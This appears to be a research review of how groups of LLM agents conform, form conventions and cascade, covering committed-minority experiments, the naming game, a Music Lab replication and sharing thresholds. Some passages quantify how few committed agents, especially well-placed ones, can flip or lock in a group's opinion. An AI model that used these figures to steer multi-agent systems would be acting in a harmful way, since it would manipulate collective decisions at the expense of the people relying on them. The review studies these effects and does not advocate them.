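Adding agents that never change their opinion can push a group past its tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed supporters of biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group moved to that side and stayed there after the researchers removed the committed agents. When they did the same with 225 committed supporters of non-renewable energy, a large majority, the group went back to renewable energy after the removal.

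The agents remembered nothing in either case, but after the committed agents had gone, the list still showed each remaining agent a large majority for the new opinion. The agent usually adopted that opinion, which kept the majority in place for the next one. On renewable energy, the agents' own bias was strong enough to outweigh even that majority.

The same mathematics gives the number of committed agents needed. Suppose there are z committed agents, all with opinion s (+1 or −1), for each ordinary agent. An ordinary agent then sees an average opinion of (m + zs)/(1 + z) instead of m. With this average in the formula for P, the ordinary agents behave like a group with a weaker majority force, β/(1 + z), and a shifted bias, h(1 + z) + zs. The limit h_c then applies as before.

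In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, moving a group of 50 off A takes about 20 committed supporters of B. After they leave, the group settles at −0.87. Moving it back to A takes only about two committed supporters of A, because they push in the direction of the agents' own bias. So a defender who knows which way the agents lean has a much easier job than an attacker.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that small groups of attackers can move the whole group, and report that in some cases fewer than 10% of agents were enough. They link such low thresholds to pairs deep inside the vulnerable region, but their formula implies that thresholds are higher there, because conformity is strong. It gives low thresholds near the region's edge, where the majority force is barely above 1 or where a small push in the direction of the agents' bias frees a stuck group.

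They also raised and lowered the number of committed agents in stages, and found that groups switched sides at different points on the way up and on the way down. This is a sign of hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history. But they allowed only 50 updates at each stage before measuring, or about one per agent if each update involves a single agent, as in their main protocol. Any group will lag behind changes that fast, so part of the gap may come from the speed of the test. The group that stayed shifted after its 35 committed agents had left is better evidence of hysteresis.

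### The limit on group size

Earlier work suggested that very large groups would be safe from this kind of lock-in because they could not agree. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; first appeared in 2024) used the same protocol with neutral options, so h was close to zero. In most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew.

Full agreement requires more than β > 1. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore averages fewer than one dissenter only if β is above (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they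 tested.

Newer models do not seem to have this limit. In the 2026 study, the majority force of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. Both trends make lock-in more likely. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the neutral test with six models. The majority force declined with group size in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but not in DeepSeek's chat model, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

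GPT-4o's decline also disappeared when Itkin told it how many agents held each opinion. Itkin concludes that the limit came from misreading long lists. That is probably not quite right, because GPT-4o could tell which opinion was more common in a long list when that was all Itkin asked, and the 2025 paper found no major problem with simple counting. It seems more likely that GPT-4o counted less carefully when asked which opinion to support. Either way, a developer who adds a running tally to a long discussion thread could accidentally remove the limit.

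### Why more agents may not mean more opinions

If 47 of 50 agents agree because each has copied the rest, their agreement is worth far less than 47 separate judgments. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, show that the number of judgments that really count can stay small however many agents join. In their model every agent starts with its own independent estimate of some quantity, all equally accurate, and the agents then repeatedly revise their estimates in the light of one another's. The final average is a weighted sum of the starting estimates. If qᵢ is the weight of agent i's starting estimate, the effective sample size is

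N_eff = 1 / Σqᵢ²

With 1,000 equal weights, N_eff is 1,000. If two agents carry half the weight each, it is 2, and the other 998 add nothing.

The weights depend on how agents divide their attention. Each agent gives every source a score that combines how much the agent has seen of that source with how prominent the source is in the network. It then weights sources in proportion to their score raised to the power 1/w, where w is the width of attention. (Liu and colleagues call this width β, but it is unrelated to the majority force.) A large w spreads attention evenly. As w shrinks, almost all the attention goes to the source with the highest score.

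Now suppose that one agent is the top source for everyone else, and that this agent has a top source of its own. With narrow attention, nearly all influence ends up with these two. Liu and colleagues prove that

N_eff ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ)², where ρ = (d − 1)e^(−g/w)

Here d is the largest number of sources any agent has, and g is the smallest gap between any agent's top two sources, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their scores. If ρ is at most ½, N_eff is at most 8, whether the population has a hundred agents or a million.

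If agents gain more sources as the population grows, ρ rises, so attention must become narrower to meet the condition on ρ that the bound requires. For example, if each agent's top source scores twice as high as the next, the attention width w must be below about 0.23 with 11 sources and below about 0.09 with 1,001. The theorem also requires the dominant pair. Even wide attention does not guarantee a full set of independent opinions, because agents with more contacts still have more influence.

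In experiments with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues gave each of 24 agents a different clue to a problem and put a confident agent with the wrong answer at the centre of the network. They narrowed or widened the agents' attention by choosing which messages each one received. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. When the researchers removed the misleading agent, narrow attention no longer caused accuracy to collapse. The experiment shows what happens when a system passes on only the most prominent messages, but not how narrowly LLMs attend to messages when they receive all of them.

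### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from simulations, and most of them are very simple. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo describing the original set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". An agent in that position has little information except what the majority chose, so it is hardly surprising that it follows the majority.

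AI agents can conform even when a question has a right answer. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the classic psychology experiments in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. According to Dolan, the models were always right when alone but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen them, more often if the group consisted of "scientists" than of "chatbots". *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared LLMs with people in group tasks where everyone first answered privately. The LLMs followed their peers more closely than people did. This helped when the majority had the better answer, but a single switch to a worse answer could turn the group's gain from discussion into a loss.

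Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied nearly the same equation to small debates, including one in which six agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. The groups mostly amplified a bias the agents already had, rather than locking in a choice that went against it. At a sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) below about 0.5, the agents often agreed on the biased choice within two rounds. Higher temperatures, fewer links between agents and mixtures of models weakened the effect. De Marzo and colleagues ran their main experiments at a temperature of 0.2 and tested nothing above 0.5, so their groups may have been unusually easy to lock in.

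Whether agents can see everyone's choices may matter even more. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a grid where each saw only four neighbours and chose between "yes" and "no". In all three small models tested, the agents' own bias far outweighed their neighbours' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, De Nobili's figures translate into a majority force of about 1.4 and a bias of about 2, far above the bias limit of 0.11 for that majority force. Even four unanimous neighbours would not have outweighed such an agent's bias. It is unclear how much of this comes from seeing only four neighbours, since small models and a built-in preference for the word "yes" could have the same effect. The weak mutual adaptation that Li, Li and Zhou found on Moltbook is consistent with this, since agents there see only part of what others post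 and have much more to respond to than a list of votes.

The word "misalignment" in the title of the 2026 study also suggests more than the experiments show. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. By that definition, a group that usually prefers pizza is misaligned when it settles on pasta, and a group with a harmful default would be misaligned if it were persuaded to abandon it. They also estimated the bias h from how models answered when shown lists of other agents' opinions, and a model may answer differently when asked alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which studied agents with memory, found that the choices of groups often differed from the preferences of single agents.

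## How groups of agents settle on conventions, and why group size matters

In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, every agent could see the whole group's opinions. Populations can also reach agreement when each agent sees only its current partner. The result is a convention, one of several equally good options that a population comes to share, such as greeting people with a handshake or a bow. Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to use the same name.

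### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play a game in which software draws two agents at random and each picks a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns its partner's choice, and the software adds the result to the agent's memory of its last five games. The prompt describes a game with a single "Player 2" and never mentions a group, so nothing rewards an agent for bringing about general agreement.

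Four agents (A, B, C and D) choosing between two names (Q and M) might play as follows. Ashery and colleagues measured the percentages for Llama 3.1 70B.

1. The agents have no memories yet and choose more or less by coin toss. A picks Q and B picks M, so both lose points. C and D both pick M and gain.
2. A meets C. After a mismatch an agent nearly always tries the other name, so A moves to M (95%). C repeats the name that worked (99%), and they match. B moves to Q (over 99%) and meets D, which has stayed with M, so they fail.
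3. A meets D, and B meets C. A and C stay with M almost without exception. B has now failed once with each name and picks M 85% of the time. D has had one success with M and then a failure, and moves to Q 84% of the time. Most likely B and C match on M, while A and D miss each other.

Three of the four agents now use M, and D has met M in two of its three games.

Agents here need to remember more than one game to settle on a name. Suppose they remembered only their latest game, repeating a name after a match and switching after a mismatch. Whenever two agents disagreed, one would switch from Q to M and the other from M to Q, so the number using each name would never change. Remembering older games prevents this, because an agent that has often matched on M can stay with M after one mismatch.

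### Neutral agents, lopsided groups

In the main experiments, groups of 24 copies of one model chose from a list of ten letters. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of every model settled on one shared letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about round 15. If a round means as many games as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 games by that round. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

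Luck alone does not explain which letter won. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, their groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred overwhelmingly, so a shared preference explains that result. When the only options were Q and M, each of the four models chose the two letters about equally often over thousands of first moves. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that lopsided about 8% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the other three results.

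The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. In the example above, B failed with M, then failed with Q, and went back to M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences give M a small advantage, and every extra match on M increases that advantage. Llama 3.1's choices were balanced over the first two games, but by the third, 56% were for M.

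"Unbiased" agents are therefore neutral only on their first move. Each agent already showed the preference when responding to certain histories, and a tester would find it by showing those histories to a single agent. But it is still a group effect, because agents in the independent baseline split evenly.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one letter and made some agents always use the other letter. The table shows the smallest group of these committed agents that got the rest to switch.

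| Model | Group size | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In the Llama groups, M was harder to replace than Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In an experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

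The range of 2% to 67% is easy to over-interpret. The 2% figure is one agent in a group of 48, and it comes from three runs in which agents remembered three games instead of five. For the other models, the committed agents had 30 rounds to succeed, so an attacker with more rounds might have needed fewer of them.

### From early luck to steady drift

The same three researchers then joined the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras to vary group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, whose final version appeared in August 2026, covers Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

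In groups of 24, interaction changed the preferences that agents showed on their first move in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", Llama and GPT-4o groups amplified an existing preference for "Mexican". With "White" and "African", agents of both models started out neutral, but their groups came to favour "African". With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups mostly settled on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. With "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

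The favoured word won more often as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Every combination of model and word pair that could reach agreement had a threshold group size above which the same word always won. This threshold ranged from 2 agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ, "Black" and "White").

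Small groups are unpredictable because a few early choices can decide which convention they adopt. Suppose a group drifts towards convention M from an even start, but tips towards convention Q if M's share ever falls below 40%. If the first choices are coin tosses, M starts below 40% in half of all groups of 3, about 17% of groups of 10 and 2% of groups of 100. In a group of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a billion. The drift is as strong in a small group as in a large one, but in a large group chance almost never moves the share far enough to overcome it.

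Each agent reads roughly five past games regardless of group size, so size does not act through the majority force here, though it could in the voting experiments.

That short memory also made the large simulations possible. With two words, each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five games can be in only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. The team recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, and the simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities. Querying the models live would have taken 20,000 calls per round for a group of 10,000 agents, and a run could last 1,000 rounds.

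To check the shortcut of using stored probabilities, the team collected 1,000 live answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memory states. According to the supplement to the preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the live and stored probabilities differed significantly in four states, about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. However, the stored values describe answers that a model gives before any reasoning. QwQ is built to reason at length before answering, and might choose differently if allowed to do so.

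The stored probabilities also allow a mean-field calculation for very large groups. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, it changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts those arriving. For most pairs of words, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on the other word is also stable but a group without memories starts on the favoured side. In large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and the group stays mixed.

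### When agents have fixed contacts

In these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities but placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, where each could play only with its contacts. Groups usually took longer to agree when agents had few contacts, up to twelve times longer when each had four. The winning word changed in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. In one, GPT-4o groups of 100,000 always chose "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but always chose "he" when each agent had four contacts.

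An attacker needs far fewer committed agents if they hold well-connected positions. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was about 3% of agents when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. Most of this gap seems to reflect how often the committed agents play, since the critical mass is nearly the same share of contacts wherever they are placed. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 contacts each, against an average of 8.6, which gives them roughly 16% of all contacts in the network. The least-connected 35% have four or five contacts each, which also gives them about 16%.

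### Groups of people and agents

Agents will often have to share conventions with people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents into groups of 24 that played 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired partners saw the same abstract figure, made from simple geometric shapes, and each described it in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The people's pay depended on this score. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

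The strength of consensus, measured as the average similarity between all the final sentences, did not move steadily in one direction:

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues interpret this as three regimes. A few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, a larger number pulls the group in two directions, and a large majority leads the people to adopt the agents' way of describing things. The shared vocabulary changed too. It included "rabbit" and "sit" when agents made up 12.5% of the group, and was mostly words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" when they made up 75%. People in groups with many agents were less happy with the final description.

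Judging by the number of participants, there was one group for each share of agents, so the curve is based on only five observations. The dip at one third is the best supported part, because consensus was also low in two other groups with that share, whose agents were told to be more accommodating or more stubborn. The dip disappeared in another group that used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The recovery at 75% agents may have little to do with interaction. To select figures for the experiment, Chen and colleagues had the same 32B model describe each one ten times independently, and kept those with an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. Independent copies of the model therefore agreed about as well as 24 people did after 40 rounds, and in the 75% group, more than half of all pairs consisted of two agents. Similarity would also dip in the middle of the curve if people and agents each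 kept to their own style, because mixed pairs are most common in evenly divided groups. Some influence did occur, since in every group with at least one third agents, the people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. But showing that the curve is a group effect would require a baseline without interaction.

### Three objections

The games are artificial. Real agents seldom earn points for saying the same word, and nothing rewards a match on a forum such as Moltbook, where Li, Li and Zhou found no stable consensus. Within the game, the main results hold under many changes. Ashery and colleagues found biased conventions with two other prompt styles and with random strings in place of letters. A version of Llama 3.1 not trained to follow instructions also developed a bias by its second game. In the 2026 study, bias still emerged and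 grew with group size when agents could give short reasons for their choices, though the team has not confirmed that preferences also reverse in that setting.

The order in which agents see the options can affect how quickly and reliably they agree. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models with ten names, which every agent initially saw in the same order. Groups agreed quickly, mainly because the agents already favoured the same names. When each agent got its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw does not affect their results.

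A second objection is that each population used copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from the same family, and did this for seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. They used a variant without rewards, in which one agent speaks and the other only listens. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string, which filled its agents' memories at the start. Groups of 24 still reached agreement, and in every family the strongest model's label won most often. In even contests between a larger and a smaller model, the larger won 67% to 83% of the time. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their contests, which is not clearly different from equal chances.

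This is probably because larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so new labels affect what they say less. They behave a little like a committed minority, although they still change their choices. The result also shows that conventions form among models other than the older ones used in the 2025 experiments.

The third objection is that the game may have appeared in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed fourteen models the rules and asked what the rules resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the simulation code that narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which would make agreement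 almost automatic.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend that rule as a standard part of the naming game, and add that it treats all names alike and so cannot explain why one is favoured. They asked the models whether each was facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents kept their first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would go on using different names. A memorised script would also not explain why committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 abandons one unprompted.

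The reply is convincing about which name wins and how easily it is displaced, but less so about why conventions form at all, because a group that already knows matching is rewarded and successful names are worth repeating is much of the way to forming one. This hardly matters for predicting how deployed agents will behave, because they will have been trained on the same literature. It matters much more to anyone using such groups to learn how conventions arise among people.

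## Cascades from popularity counts and through networks of contacts

In the naming game, an agent learns about its population one partner at a time. Online, it more often sees a total, such as 4,000 downloads or shares by 12 of the accounts it follows. From a total, later arrivals can see what others chose but not why. In 1992 economists showed that this can lead even perfectly sensible people to make the same wrong choice.

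### The classic information cascade

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, modelled people who decide one after another and look at earlier decisions because these may reflect useful information. They copy one another instead of using their own information, and the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached a similar conclusion for a simpler choice, whether to adopt or reject something.

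Suppose a new gadget is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what everyone before them did, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced. Say the gadget is in fact good.

1. The first person has only the hint and follows it.
2. The second person can work out the first person's hint from the choice. If the second hint agrees with it, the second person makes the same choice. If not, the two hints cancel and a coin decides.
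3. Suppose the first two people both adopted, but the third has a bad hint. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 if the gadget is good, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195 if it is bad. A bad hint has a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Multiplying gives 0.179 against 0.137, so the gadget is still 57% likely to be good, and the third person adopts despite the hint.
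4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted with either hint, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Each pair therefore has a 59.5% chance of starting a cascade on the right option, a 19.5% chance of starting one on the wrong option and a 21% chance of starting none. About one cascade in four (0.195 / 0.79) is on the wrong option, and more than 99% of groups are in a cascade after six people.

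Someone who ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of a thousand does only slightly better than a person alone. If 25 people pooled their hints and voted, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The crowd leaves nearly all its information unused because people see each other's actions but not the hints behind them. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) states that "actions filter private information", and that once actions stop depending on private hints, later actions may add no information.

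The one-in-four figure assumes that people with balanced evidence toss a coin. If they followed their own hint instead, only about 16% of cascades would be wrong, because a cascade would then start only when one side had two more hints than the other.

Such a cascade is also fragile, however many people have joined it, because it rests on the evidence of the first few. If one bad hint were made public after the first two adoptions, the next person with a bad private hint would reject the gadget. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why a little news can suddenly reverse a fad.

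This is a stricter kind of cascade than the one defined at the start of the report, because private information stops mattering altogether. In most experiments with LLM agents, private information still matters, but less.

### Music Lab with LLM agents

The best-known test of popularity counts on people is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the site, called worlds, where people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. A ninth, independent world showed no counts. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with the eight worlds that had counts listing the songs by number of downloads. The counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable,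 especially in the ordered list.

Hashemi and colleagues adapted this experiment for LLM agents. They generated 48 new songs with a music program, so that no model could have been trained on them, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent acted.

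For each of 13 models, the team ran 17 worlds in which every agent used that model. The independent world had 1,440 agents and showed no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each showed counts next to titles in random order (weak influence), and another eight of the same size showed counts and listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence). That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

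Two measures describe the results. Let p_w(i) be song i's share of all recommendations in world w, and p_ind(i) its share in the independent world. The divergence of world w is

D_w = Σᵢ p_w(i) · log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

where the sum runs over all 48 songs. It is zero if the agents recommended the songs in the same proportions as agents deciding alone, and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. (The team first added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a share of zero would make the formula break down.)

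The unpredictability of a song is the average difference between its shares in two worlds of the same kind. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, so

uᵢ = (1/28) Σ |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of worlds j and k. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over the 48 songs. For the baseline, the team split the independent world at random into two halves of 720 agents, compared their shares, and averaged over 1,000 such splits.

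A group effect can produce high divergence but low unpredictability. Suppose there are only two songs, and agents acting alone recommend each equally often. If popularity counts shift the shares to 90% and 10%, with the same song ahead in every world, divergence is 0.37 (using natural logarithms) and unpredictability is zero. If one song leads in half the worlds and the other leads in the rest, divergence is still 0.37, but unpredictability rises because chance determines which song wins.

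### What the counts did

Popularity counts shifted recommendations and, in all 13 models, made them less predictable. When agents decided alone, unpredictability was close to zero, so the differences between worlds came almost entirely from interaction.

Eight of the models answered without reasoning first: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. Five reasoned first: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models that did not reason diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. They were also nearly twice as unpredictable. GPT-5 nano was the exception among the reasoning models, since under strong influence it diverged more than some of the models that did not reason.

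Putting popular songs at the top of the list increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, and unpredictability in every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

The team also checked how far the first 30 agents in a world determined the outcome. The table gives correlations for two predictors of a song's share, where 1 is a perfect match. The "appeal" columns show the correlation between a song's share and its share in the independent world. The "first 30" columns show the correlation between the choices of the first 30 agents and those of all later agents.

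| Population | Appeal, weak | Appeal, strong | First 30, weak | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents' choices could predict later choices well even without influence, because agents running the same model share its tastes. In that case, though, 1,440 independent agents should predict the later choices better than the first 30 do. The independent agents were instead worse predictors in every model under strong influence, and in every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, which had little to do with the songs the model preferred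 when choosing alone.

### Do better models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic tasks, coding, general problem-solving and scientific reasoning. Higher-scoring models diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline also fell as scores rose, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.72.

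It is hard to tell whether capability or reasoning is responsible, because most of the high-scoring models also reasoned. DeepSeek's two models suggest that reasoning matters in its own right. They score similarly on the index (19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 for DeepSeek-V3.1), but under strong influence the correlation with independent appeal was 0.63 for R1, which reasons, and only 0.32 for V3.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 is evidence against this, since it reached 0.67 without reasoning. These comparisons cover only three of the 13 models, so neither explanation is secure.

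If the trend continues, the stronger models released since will herd less on this task. The team warns against assuming the same for harder tasks, where agents may talk to each other, be rewarded for agreeing or be penalised for dissenting.

### Self-correction

In Music Lab, the effect of bad early luck tended to fade. Visitors who played an undeserving hit could decline to download it, so good songs gained ground as choices accumulated. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this effect by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, then checking how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking.

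In the human data, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the LLM populations, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The reasoning models diverged less, but they did not reliably correct themselves either.

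LLM agents could also have rejected an undeserving hit, because they read the lyrics before recommending a song. However, they saw the counts again at that point, and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned popularity in every log. A lack of preferences does not explain the absence of correction, since each model's independent agents had clear and stable favourites. Each world had 720 agents, and a longer run might have shown some correction.

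### Why the comparison with people is weak

On average, the LLM populations diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Their unpredictability was closer to the human level. Reasoning models averaged modestly above that level, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it under strong influence. The other eight models averaged more than twice the human level.

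The two experiments differed in much more than their participants. People listened to songs by real bands, while agents read machine-written lyrics. People chose how many songs to try, about 3.7 on average, but agents always tried four. People then decided whether to download a song for themselves, and agents decided whether to recommend it to others. In the weak condition, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Any of these differences could change how much the counts influenced choices. For example, when the team let agents try 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained.

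Divergence probably exaggerates the gap for another reason. LLM agents deciding alone already concentrated on the same songs because of a shared cause. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs do equally well and approaches 1 when one song takes everything, averaged 0.45, against 0.19 for people. This concentration leaves many songs with a tiny independent share, and the divergence formula gives rises from a tiny share a lot of weight. A song that climbs from 0.1% to 5.1% adds almost four times as much to divergence as one that climbs from 2% to 7%, although both gain five points. Unpredictability uses plain differences between shares, so it is the safer measure for comparing LLM agents with people.

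People strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence therefore probably came from a reluctance to scroll, which would mean that people responded less to the counts than their figures suggest.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. Their comparisons among models are already matched, because every model saw the same songs and instructions.

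### Thresholds and contacts

Everyone in a Music Lab world sees the same popularity counts, whereas each agent on a social network sees only what its own contacts have done, so a cascade there has to spread from contact to contact.

The usual theory of cascades comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who proposed in 1978 that each person joins in once a certain number of others, their threshold, have done so. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first acts unprompted, which is enough for the second, and eventually everyone joins. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act. Two nearly identical crowds can therefore behave very differently.

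In 2002 Duncan Watts applied the idea to networks, setting each person's threshold as a fraction of their contacts. A threshold of 20% means 2 sharers among 10 contacts have the same effect as 20 among 100. Baumann and Starnini measured an LLM agent's response instead of assuming such a rule.

The team told the small model mistral:7b that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a post, said that m of the k peers the user follows supported it, and asked whether to reshare it, yes or no. The share of yes answers in 200 tries is f(m, k). The team measured it for four short political posts (two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights) at 147 values of k up to 155.

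An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts shared it, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table shows how many contacts had to share a post before the agent was more likely than not to share it too. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Contacts | Share needed | Number needed |
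|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

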